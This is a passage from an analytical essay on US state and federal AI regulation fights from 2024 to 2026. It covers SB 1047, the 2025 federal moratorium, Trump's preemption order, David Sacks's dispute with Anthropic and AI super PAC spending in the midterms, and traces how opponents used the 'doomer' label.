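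NetChoice had wanted California to regulate the misuse of models rather than their development. A few months later, it opposed Virginia's HB 2094, which was largely about uses. HB 2094 also put duties on developers, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other, but NetChoice's opposition suggests that rewriting California's SB 1047 around uses would not have won its support.

Opponents also argued by association in the fights over discrimination bills, but with a different label. R Street's Adam Thierer warned of a "woke AI train" crossing the states, and Dhillon called the thinking behind Colorado's law a "radical, far left worldview". As in 2024, opponents mostly kept the ruder language out of formal letters. R Street's letter to Youngkin, which Thierer co-signed, doesn't use the word "woke". If nobody had called for a pause, opponents of SB 1047 might have found another name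 for its supporters, perhaps one about Europe or billionaires, though it might not have worked as well as "decel".

### When AI companies backed the safety movement's bill

Some people in the industry preferred SB 1047 to the discrimination bills, despite its sponsors. Elon Musk backed SB 1047, and less than two years later his company xAI sued to stop Colorado's discrimination law. But Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, so he was not a typical executive.

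Anthropic's response to SB 1047 is better evidence on whether the bill's text mattered more than its sponsors. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported in August 2024 that the company would support the bill if Wiener made several changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic gave the bill measured support only after he had made some of them. The sponsors stayed the same, so Anthropic was responding to the amendments. But the company already took catastrophic risk seriously, and the same amendments did not win over Google, Meta or OpenAI.

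Even Ball, who had argued that SB 1047 reflected its backers' wider aims, thought a worse kind of bill might follow. He warned against rules on uses of AI, especially impact assessments for "high stakes" decisions, in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional the day after the veto. Colorado had already passed such a law, and Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill five months later. Ball called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of people who wanted technological progress, and urged it not to join forces with unions and campaigners against misinformation.

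Companies have also softened towards bills when the alternative looked worse. In June 2026, CalChamber called AB 2023, a new bill on children and chatbots, "an important step in the right direction" (CalChamber 2026). It still opposed the bill unless it was amended, but wanted legislators to settle the matter rather than leave it to ballot initiatives, which would give companies less say. The identity of AB 2023's supporters doesn't explain why this response differed from the one to AB 1064.

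### How comparable are these bills?

The comparison shows that companies will fight state AI bills hard even when they have no doomers to point to. It is much weaker evidence of whether the doomer argument strengthened the opposition to SB 1047, because the bills differed in other important ways.

SB 1047's duties fell on a few large developers, while Colorado's law reached hospitals, lenders and employers that merely used AI, which is why their associations signed letters about it. More businesses had a direct reason to object to Colorado's law, so it might have met strong opposition even if the doomer argument was a major cause of opposition in California.

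The governors also differed. Polis had co-founded Techstars, a startup accelerator whose chief executive signed the 2024 protest letter, and he later supported the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Youngkin was a pro-business Republican, and he made his decision two months after President Trump took office promising to remove barriers to AI. Either governor could have disliked a costly bill without hearing claims about doomers.

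Comparing SB 1047 with AB 1064 removes that difference, since Newsom vetoed both within 13 months. He was willing to reject even a bill to protect children, a popular cause, when he thought it went too far. But he may have needed less persuading to veto AB 1064, because it would have barred companies from offering certain chatbots to minors, while SB 1047 mostly required precautions.

The startups are probably the best place to look for an added effect. More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047, warning that its vague language could "kill California tech", though the bill exempted almost all of them. In Colorado, founders and investors protested against a law that could have applied to their companies. Some of the California founders depended on open models and had reason to fear that Meta would stop releasing them. Others may have believed the warnings from Chau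 and others that the bill's backers would soon target smaller companies too. The letters don't show how many founders were in each group.

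## How was the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws argued for and defeated?

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It gave the companies that had been fighting AI bills state by state a chance to stop nearly all of them at once. The moratorium would not have paused AI development, and it put no federal rules in place of the state ones. States could not have enforced a safety law like SB 1047 or Colorado's discrimination law, so the moratorium would have helped the industry more than any governor's veto. The House passed it in May as part of a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1.

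Hardly any of the moratorium's backers mentioned doomers, even though the high stakes gave them every reason to use whatever arguments they thought would work.

### The House and Senate versions

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium in mid-May. The revised text, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, covered "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws but would have had little reason to, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* points out. Late changes exempted laws that carried criminal penalties. The House then passed the budget bill containing the moratorium by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.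 The bill was mostly about taxes and spending, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought of AI.

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because they had only 53 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority. However, the Byrd Rule restricts provisions in such bills whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried to give the moratorium a budgetary purpose. He argued in committee that it would "safeguard" $500 million for modernising federal computer systems with AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). The argument was weak, since a state law on chatbots or hiring has little to do with the federal government's computers.

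Obernolte later called the moratorium "a messaging amendment" that its supporters had never expected to get out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). He said this after it had failed, so he may have been playing down a defeat, but his account would explain why the House text was so sweeping.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. He later agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the original, on a shorter moratorium.

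| Version (2025) | Length | States it would have bound | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May | 10 years | All | Laws with criminal penalties |
| Cruz, June | 10 years | Those that took a share of a new $500 million fund | General laws that did not single out AI, such as privacy and child safety laws |
| Blackburn and Cruz, June 29 | 5 years | The same | General laws, including on child safety and people's likenesses, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

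Cruz's committee called the new fund optional. A state could have kept its AI laws by turning down its share, which would have been about $10 million if the fund were split equally. But Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that states might be risking all $42 billion of the existing broadband programme, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

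The wording of the compromise, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), gives her warning some support. If a state took any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws, the Commerce Department could have taken back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause did not limit that penalty to the new money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, called Cruz's version nearly identical to the House's. That overstates the similarity, because a state could have refused the fund, but a state that accepted it would have taken a real risk.

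The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, twice found that Cruz's version complied with the Byrd Rule. After that, Cruz needed only Republican votes to pass it.

### Patchwork, startups and China

Shortly before the vote, Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published statements from 11 supporters of the moratorium in a press release, *ICYMI*. Nine of the 11 wanted a consistent national approach, and five of those complained of a "patchwork" of state rules. Six mentioned American leadership or competitiveness, though only the American Innovators Network, a startup lobby, named China. Four warned about the cost to startups or small businesses. None mentioned doomers, effective altruism, extinction or a pause on AI development.

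The committee chose these statements, and its staff would probably have left out anything embarrassing. But supporters made a similar case elsewhere. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies in the race with China, according to Bellan and Zeff (2025), in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was also the top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Even when Digital Liberty, which supported preemption, brought up SB 1047 in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, it complained about liability.

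Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counted over a thousand state and local AI bills in less than half a year. That figure reflects how busy legislators were more than the burden on companies, which only have to comply with bills that pass. Cruz's committee also complained, in a one-page summary quoted by GovTech, that "a single state" should not set the rules for the whole country. This fits awkwardly with the complaint about a patchwork, because if every company followed California's rules, there would be only one set of rules, though they might be too strict.

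Cruz linked the moratorium's opponents to China and the political left. In a June interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation, he said that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China" and siding with "the DEI speech police". On June 30 he told the Senate that "outside interests" had opposed his compromise with Blackburn. He named China, Gavin Newsom, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass, "Comrade" Mamdani (Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York), the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, transgender groups and "radical leftwing groups" that he said wanted to "mandate woke AI".

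Cruz was arguing by association. He said in one sentence that the deal protected children and artists, but he spent much longer on who disliked it. He gave no source for China's opinion of the compromise. He left out the AI safety groups, though some of them were campaigning against him. Newsom and Mamdani were probably much more useful enemies to name to Republican senators than a philanthropic movement unfamiliar to many of them.

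The main exception was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. While the budget bill was pending, he attacked what he called an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" on the podcast he co-hosts, according to *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast*, a hostile account by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had supported SB 1047. Mowshowitz normally ignored such remarks but answered these because of the moratorium. Sacks was the most powerful person in Washington using this language, but he used it on a podcast, and Cruz did not repeat it in his floor speech.

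### Children, musicians and states' rights

Blackburn mainly argued that Congress had failed to protect people from new technology and should not stop states from doing so. She told the Senate that it had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", and named bills on online privacy and AI copies of people's voices that had not become law. She said states were the ones protecting children online and entertainers' names and likenesses.

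In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, an article written after the vote, Blackburn (2025) gave examples of state action on AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Arkansas had acted against AI-generated sexual images of real people, and North Dakota had banned people from using AI-powered robots and drones to stalk others. She also wanted to protect conservatives from technology companies, and Republicans had held this grievance against the companies since long before ChatGPT.

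Other Republicans raised similar points. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told her followers that the moratorium would stop Texas from enforcing its new laws against AI-generated child pornography. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and worried about losing popular internet grants.

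Opponents of the moratorium also included 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, though Blackburn put the number of attorneys general at 37. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, called the moratorium a licence to sell "dangerous products with impunity", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

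The compromise did not win these groups over. It exempted child safety and likeness laws only if they put no undue or disproportionate burden on AI, and a company could have argued in court that almost any effective law failed that test. The Consumer Federation of America said in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) that the deal was worse than the original provision. A church's media ministry and a writers' union were among those who attacked it on June 30, in statements that the Commerce Committee's website collects in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. By that night Blackburn had abandoned the deal and, with Cantwell, proposed removing the moratorium.

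### What the 99–1 vote measured

The 99–1 vote makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Cruz believed that his compromise "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. When she did not, he withdrew it, said many senators would prefer not to vote on the moratorium, and suggested removing it by voice vote. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. Cruz then voted with her, as did every other senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

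Before that, all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) credits "a handful" of Republican dissenters with its defeat. Probably close to half the Senate would have accepted some version of the moratorium, which helps explain why its backers tried again within months.

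### Why "doomer" fitted this coalition badly

Some AI safety groups opposed the moratorium, so anyone who wanted to blame such groups for the opposition could have pointed to examples. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly criticised the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had urged members of Congress to take up parts of SB 1047 after the veto, also opposed it. The Alliance for Secure AI was preparing advertisements about AI "going rogue" for conservative television audiences.

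But the votes that mattered were Republican, and the alliance planned to run advertisements quoting conservative politicians, including Cruz, who had expressed alarm about superhuman AI. If he had called his opponents doomers, they could have replied with his own words.

The label also didn't describe the worries of most opponents, which included harms already happening, such as voice-cloning scams and AI-generated sexual images of children. Many governors and attorneys general objected mainly to losing power to Washington, an objection that didn't depend on any opinion about AI. Safety groups were less prominent than in the SB 1047 fight, where a group known for its statement on extinction risk had co-sponsored the bill. They were a small part of a coalition whose best-known members were Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, where country music is a major industry, and Governor Sarah Huckabee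 Sanders of Arkansas, a former Trump press secretary.

The moratorium would have blocked nearly all state AI laws, which gave musicians, parents and churches a reason to join the opposition. If its backers had asked Congress to block only state laws on frontier models, they would have faced a smaller coalition in which AI safety groups were much more prominent.

Some opponents had more dramatic fears. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, celebrated the vote by writing, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now". She may have been joking, but if not, she was closer to the doomers than almost anyone else in her party. Calling her a doomer would not have helped the industry win over the populist Republicans it needed.

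### The defence bill and the leaked order

Cruz kept making the same case after the summer, warning at an Axios event of "50 contradictory standards in 50 states" and again bringing up Newsom and Bass (PolitiQuote, *Ted Cruz*). Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House hearing with "Californication" in its title that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate policy for the country (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

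In November, House Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In the first round, Cruz had only referred to the president's support, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. This time Trump campaigned openly for preemption, demanding "one Federal Standard" and saying that overregulation by the states was threatening economic growth.

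The tone also changed that month, when Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. According to Fortune (2025), he cited Weiss-Blatt's research on groups that wanted strict regulation or even moratoriums on advanced systems. Days later, a draft executive order dated November 19 leaked from the administration. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the draft's claim that state laws like those in California and Colorado were the work of "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had made almost the same accusation against Anthropic a month earlier.

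The draft also singled out SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed after the SB 1047 veto. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes the draft calling the law burdensome and "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. This repeats Lofgren's 2024 complaint about hypothetical risks, but in much ruder terms and against a much milder law than SB 1047. "Fear-based" also describes Colorado's law badly, since that law was about discrimination.

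The draft also called for suing states on the ground that their laws unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. Transformer noted that this closely resembled an idea Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. The firm had used an early version of the argument against SB 1047 in August 2024.

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. Republican governors, including Sanders and Ron DeSantis of Florida, opposed it again. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, called it "controversial" and said the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights", according to Fox News. The policy consultancy MultiState (2025) suspected that the administration had meant the draft order to pressure Congress into adding preemption to the bill. That is plausible, since the White House apparently put the order on hold while Congress was still deciding, but officials never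 confirmed it.

### What Trump signed in December

Trump signed a revised order on December 11. It dropped the draft's attack on "fear-based" regulation, as the National Law Review noted, and no longer mentioned SB 53 or catastrophic risk. The final text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives three reasons for overriding state laws: a patchwork of 50 systems is hard on startups, some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and some regulate beyond their borders. Colorado's law is the only one it criticises by name.

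The doomer argument was in a draft of the presidential order three weeks before the order was issued, but someone removed it. The administration did not explain the change. It may have wanted to avoid insulting Republican governors, or its lawyers may have preferred reasons they could defend in court.

Removing the insult made little difference to laws like SB 53, because the order still gave officials several ways to attack them:

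- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

The last of these is the most relevant to bills that make companies publish safety plans. Trump also asked Sacks and another adviser to draft a law preempting state rules, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI. The exemption for child safety looks like a concession to the people who had defeated the moratorium. Trump made no similar exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

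KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* reports that Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, welcomed Trump's order for giving companies room "while Congress finishes the job". Newsom accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con".

### The order since then

Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that the order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. It depended on agencies and courts. State lawmakers of both parties said they would keep pursuing AI laws, according to Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025), and nearly 40 states had adopted or enacted AI measures that year.

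In January 2026 Sacks was still worried that "1,200 different AI laws" could make America lose the AI race, and blamed a "fit of pessimism". Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) linked his remarks to Bernie Sanders's call the previous month for a moratorium on building data centres. The article thus mentions a proposed ban alongside ordinary state laws, but it is unclear whether Sacks or the reporter connected them.

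The Justice Department set up its litigation task force that month. Its first test was xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, a federal court suspended enforcement three days after the department joined the case. The suit probably added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators to replace the law, but they had been trying to rewrite it long before the order, so it is hard to give the order much credit.

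By November 2026 the administration's interests had widened, and the Justice Department had created another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The new task force is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's own AI task force.

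## How did officials and political campaigns use the "doomer" label in 2025 and 2026?

The draft order's language about fear and regulatory capture closely followed a post by David Sacks. On October 14, 2025, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

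Those who talked this way about SB 1047 in 2024 were mostly investors, founders and newsletter writers. Sacks, by contrast, was the president's adviser on AI. By the time he posted, a campaign group with more than $100 million in pledges was preparing to punish legislators who wrote AI safety bills.

### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks was answering Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who had just shared the text of a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, Clark compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures. He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He also called himself a technology optimist and expected the leading labs to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure the following year.

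Clark's requests were mild. He wanted AI companies to listen more to unions, religious leaders and the general public. He also wanted people to force companies to publish data on jobs, on users' mental health and on AI systems that don't behave as intended. Disclosure is the lightest kind of regulation, and he did not ask for a pause. A suspicious reader could still quote his view that a coming crisis would give policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and point out that he wanted policy ideas ready in advance. But people who expect a disaster usually want a plan before it happens.

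Sacks accused Anthropic's leaders of scaring people for commercial gain, which is not quite the same as calling them doomers or decels. The doomer label implies that they believe their warnings too much, while Sacks's accusation suggests that they exaggerate. A company can sincerely fear its product and also profit from rules about it, but the two charges need different evidence.

The quarrel was partly about party loyalty. Sacks had accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Axios' *New AI battle* noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had backed Kamala Harris for president and stayed away from White House technology events. The article also said both sides could be accused of hypocrisy, since Sacks came from venture capital and Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology it feared.

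Amodei replied a week later, and spent much of *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) on how well Anthropic got on with the administration. He cited a $200 million defence agreement and the company's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He said Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was too slow. That law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

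The exemption makes it hard to argue that SB 53 was meant to crush startups. A stronger capture argument would be that the law puts Anthropic's large rivals at a disadvantage. A company that already writes safety plans can comply cheaply with a law requiring them, while a competitor that has neglected them has to catch up. That would give Anthropic a commercial reason to support such laws, but the advantage would hardly be enough to explain years of warnings about catastrophe.

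The claim about a "state regulatory frenzy" was even weaker. Anthropic had supported SB 53 and, more cautiously, SB 1047, but many of the bills that worried industry, including Colorado's and Virginia's, were unrelated to Anthropic's concerns. Even Reid Hoffman, whom supporters of SB 1047 had named among its wealthy opponents, took Anthropic's side, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

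Sacks renewed the charge in August 2026, after leaving the White House. The investor Gavin Baker claimed on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the alleged remark hubristic and again accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). He then warned on X against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China.

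That objection applies to the licensing system in the Sanders–Casar bill, which its sponsors announced a few weeks later, but not to SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to wait for approval.

By then Sacks had better grounds for thinking that Anthropic wanted to slow AI down. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. In August Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while helping smaller ones. But the July letter asked for pacing, not a ban, and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it too. If Amodei meant what he wrote about smaller companies, he was also proposing roughly the opposite of the regulatory capture that Sacks described.

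### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The campaign group was Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It has one arm for Democratic races, Think Big, and another for Republican ones, American Mission.

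The group's first big target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on safety plans and incident reports. Bores (2026) recalled in The Nation that he learned in November 2025 that the group had made him its top enemy, and that three weeks later it promised to spend at least $10 million against him.

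Bores was an obvious target for the "doomer" label because he had written a law about catastrophic risk and had support from people who worried about it. Think Big's representatives used the word, but only to reporters. In the advertising lines that reporters quoted, the group attacked him over immigration and corporate money.

| When (2026) | Who was speaking | Audience | The charge |
|---|---|---|---|
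| January | Josh Vlasto, who works with the group | Reporters | Bores wrote his bill "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters" |
| January | Think Big advertisement | Voters | Bores made money "enabling ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency |
| February | Jesse Hunt, a strategist for the group | Reporters | Policymakers may "fall prey to fringe ideology" |
| February | Think Big advertisement | Voters | "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" |
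| June | Think Big advertisement, during a televised debate | Voters | Corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores |

City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) presents Vlasto's statement and the first advertisement side by side. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* is the source for the second advertisement and Hunt's remark. Hunt, speaking about AI regulation generally, asked of candidates' policies, "How doomer do we get here". Fortune (2026) described the debate advertisement.

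The immigration attack concerned Bores's earlier job at Palantir, a data company with an ICE contract. He said he had never worked on that contract and had left because of it. City & State confirmed that his time there overlapped with the contract, but noted that the controversy began well before he left. His campaign demanded that Think Big withdraw the advertisement, and the group refused. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, backed Leading the Future. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to its Republican arm rather than to Think Big.

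Political advertisers usually choose the attack they expect to work best, so Think Big's choice of ICE suggests that its strategists thought "doomer" would work less well with Manhattan Democrats. Those voters strongly dislike ICE, while an advertisement calling Bores a doomer would have had to explain the word and then what was wrong with safety plans. The strategists might have chosen differently in a Republican district, and the label might still have lost him some votes in Manhattan.

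Leading the Future may have had a different purpose in using the word with reporters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that groups like Leading the Future partly want to send a signal to other politicians. He thought the group was warning them that they would become targets if they led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input. State legislators read the political press, so Vlasto's remark could reach those who would write future bills like the RAISE Act, even if few voters saw it.

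Bores lost the June 23 primary to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. According to Rogelberg, AI safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Stan gave a similar figure for Leading the Future but attributed about $15 million of the support for Bores to Public First, a network of super PACs that received large contributions from Anthropic.

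The result was mixed for Leading the Future. Lasher was already the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him, so it is unclear whether the industry helped defeat Bores, an author of a moderate bill. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same kind of regulation as Bores. On election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

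### The midterm results

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Leading the Future did badly. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts three competitive general-election races that the group entered, and it lost all three. The largest was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million, by Stan's figure, on the Republican Darline Graham. Most of its wins were in safe seats. It finished with just over $20 million unspent.

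Public First supports stronger safeguards and backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who will represent San Francisco in Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to make it embarrassing to take AI industry money. All ten people they targeted in the general election lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups targeted.

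Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the Democratic wave. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so a group that attacked Republicans would have looked effective whatever it said about AI. Public First's record best illustrates this, since its network won when it backed Democrats and mostly lost when it backed Republicans. By Gage's totals, super PACs that wanted stricter rules also outspent the industry's, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

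The super PACs' overall win rates are a poor measure of their influence because they include many seats that were never in doubt. White (2026) wrote in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI groups were undefeated in races they were always going to win. According to Stan, Sam Altman had concluded by October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026) wrote in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs changed tactics that month as they faced a backlash from both parties.

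When candidates did campaign on AI, they often talked about data centres. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran ads accusing her of caring more about the president's data centre than about the cost of living. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. But that count means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

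It is unclear how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), found that only 1% named it as what drove their vote. Yet in an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both results can be right, because people can consider an issue important without ranking it first. Neither result measures what voters thought of "doomers".

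Still, the result may weaken the threat that Kovacevich described. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts that members of Congress will fear the industry's super PACs less than they did. A group that lost its competitive races will have trouble frightening legislators with the same threat in 2027. Its supporters can also work through a newer group, Innovation Council Action, whose directors include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026).

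### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, eight weeks before the election, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X that reached a very large audience, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He thought preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

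Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared its reach with that of a similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. He suggested that public anger about data centres had made people receptive to it. He also thought the post might have spread partly because it was already spreading, which would make its popularity poor evidence that Coxon was right.

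Politicians used the post to support very different policies. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to "hit pause". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois also wanted federal action, but pointed to the disclosure and audit law he had already signed. The Daily Wire counted 22 governors and members of Congress who responded with calls for regulation, including three Republicans. One of the Republicans was Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium on state AI laws and now called the risk "scary as hell".

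For once, then, a prominent ban call and support for a moderate law appeared in the same burst of news, and critics attacked them together. The Daily Wire called the resignation "an op". Its writer suspected that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted regulation to eliminate its competitors, and offered three main pieces of evidence:

- Coxon had joined Anthropic only months earlier, yet The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready when he quit.
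- Officers of three AI policy groups shared his post within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received money on the advice of a fund tied to Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. One was Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 1047.
- Brian Chau, who had campaigned against SB 1047, found Coxon's photograph on the website of a British group that specialised in influence campaigns.

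The first point suggests that Coxon planned his publicity, which is common when people resign in protest. The second is much weaker than it looks, because Tallinn is one of the biggest donors in AI safety. It is unsurprising that he funded three AI safety groups, and people who work at such groups would notice a front-page warning quickly. Chau's discovery, if correct, shows that Coxon had political experience. None of this shows that Anthropic planned the resignation. A ban on improving models would also have applied to Anthropic, and Coxon had just publicly said that the company was behaving irresponsibly. When Fox News asked him, Coxon denied coordinating with anyone.

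However, the Daily Wire's writer thought the government should take the danger seriously and that it would be unwise to let AI companies operate without any rules.

Other conservative commentators focused on timing. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) presented the warning as coinciding with a push for new regulations. In *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, published in HotAir, Strom (2026) wrote that the "AI doomer hype machine" had gone into overdrive. He compared it to the response to COVID, in which he thought politicians had frightened people to gain power. He quoted the columnist Miranda Devine, who found it suspicious that Democrats had discovered an "AI apocalypse" just before the midterms.

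Strom proposed making AI companies liable for harm, which he thought would curb recklessness better than government regulations. SB 1047 had also relied mainly on liability. Strom may have had a different kind of liability in mind, but despite his dislike of "doomers," he did not go as far as opposing moderate rules.

These commentators were writing for ordinary conservative readers, so by September the word "doomer" had spread beyond investors, officials and reporters. Most HotAir readers already know which side they are on, though, so this was different from a campaign paying to show the word to undecided voters.

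### The attack on Sam Altman's home

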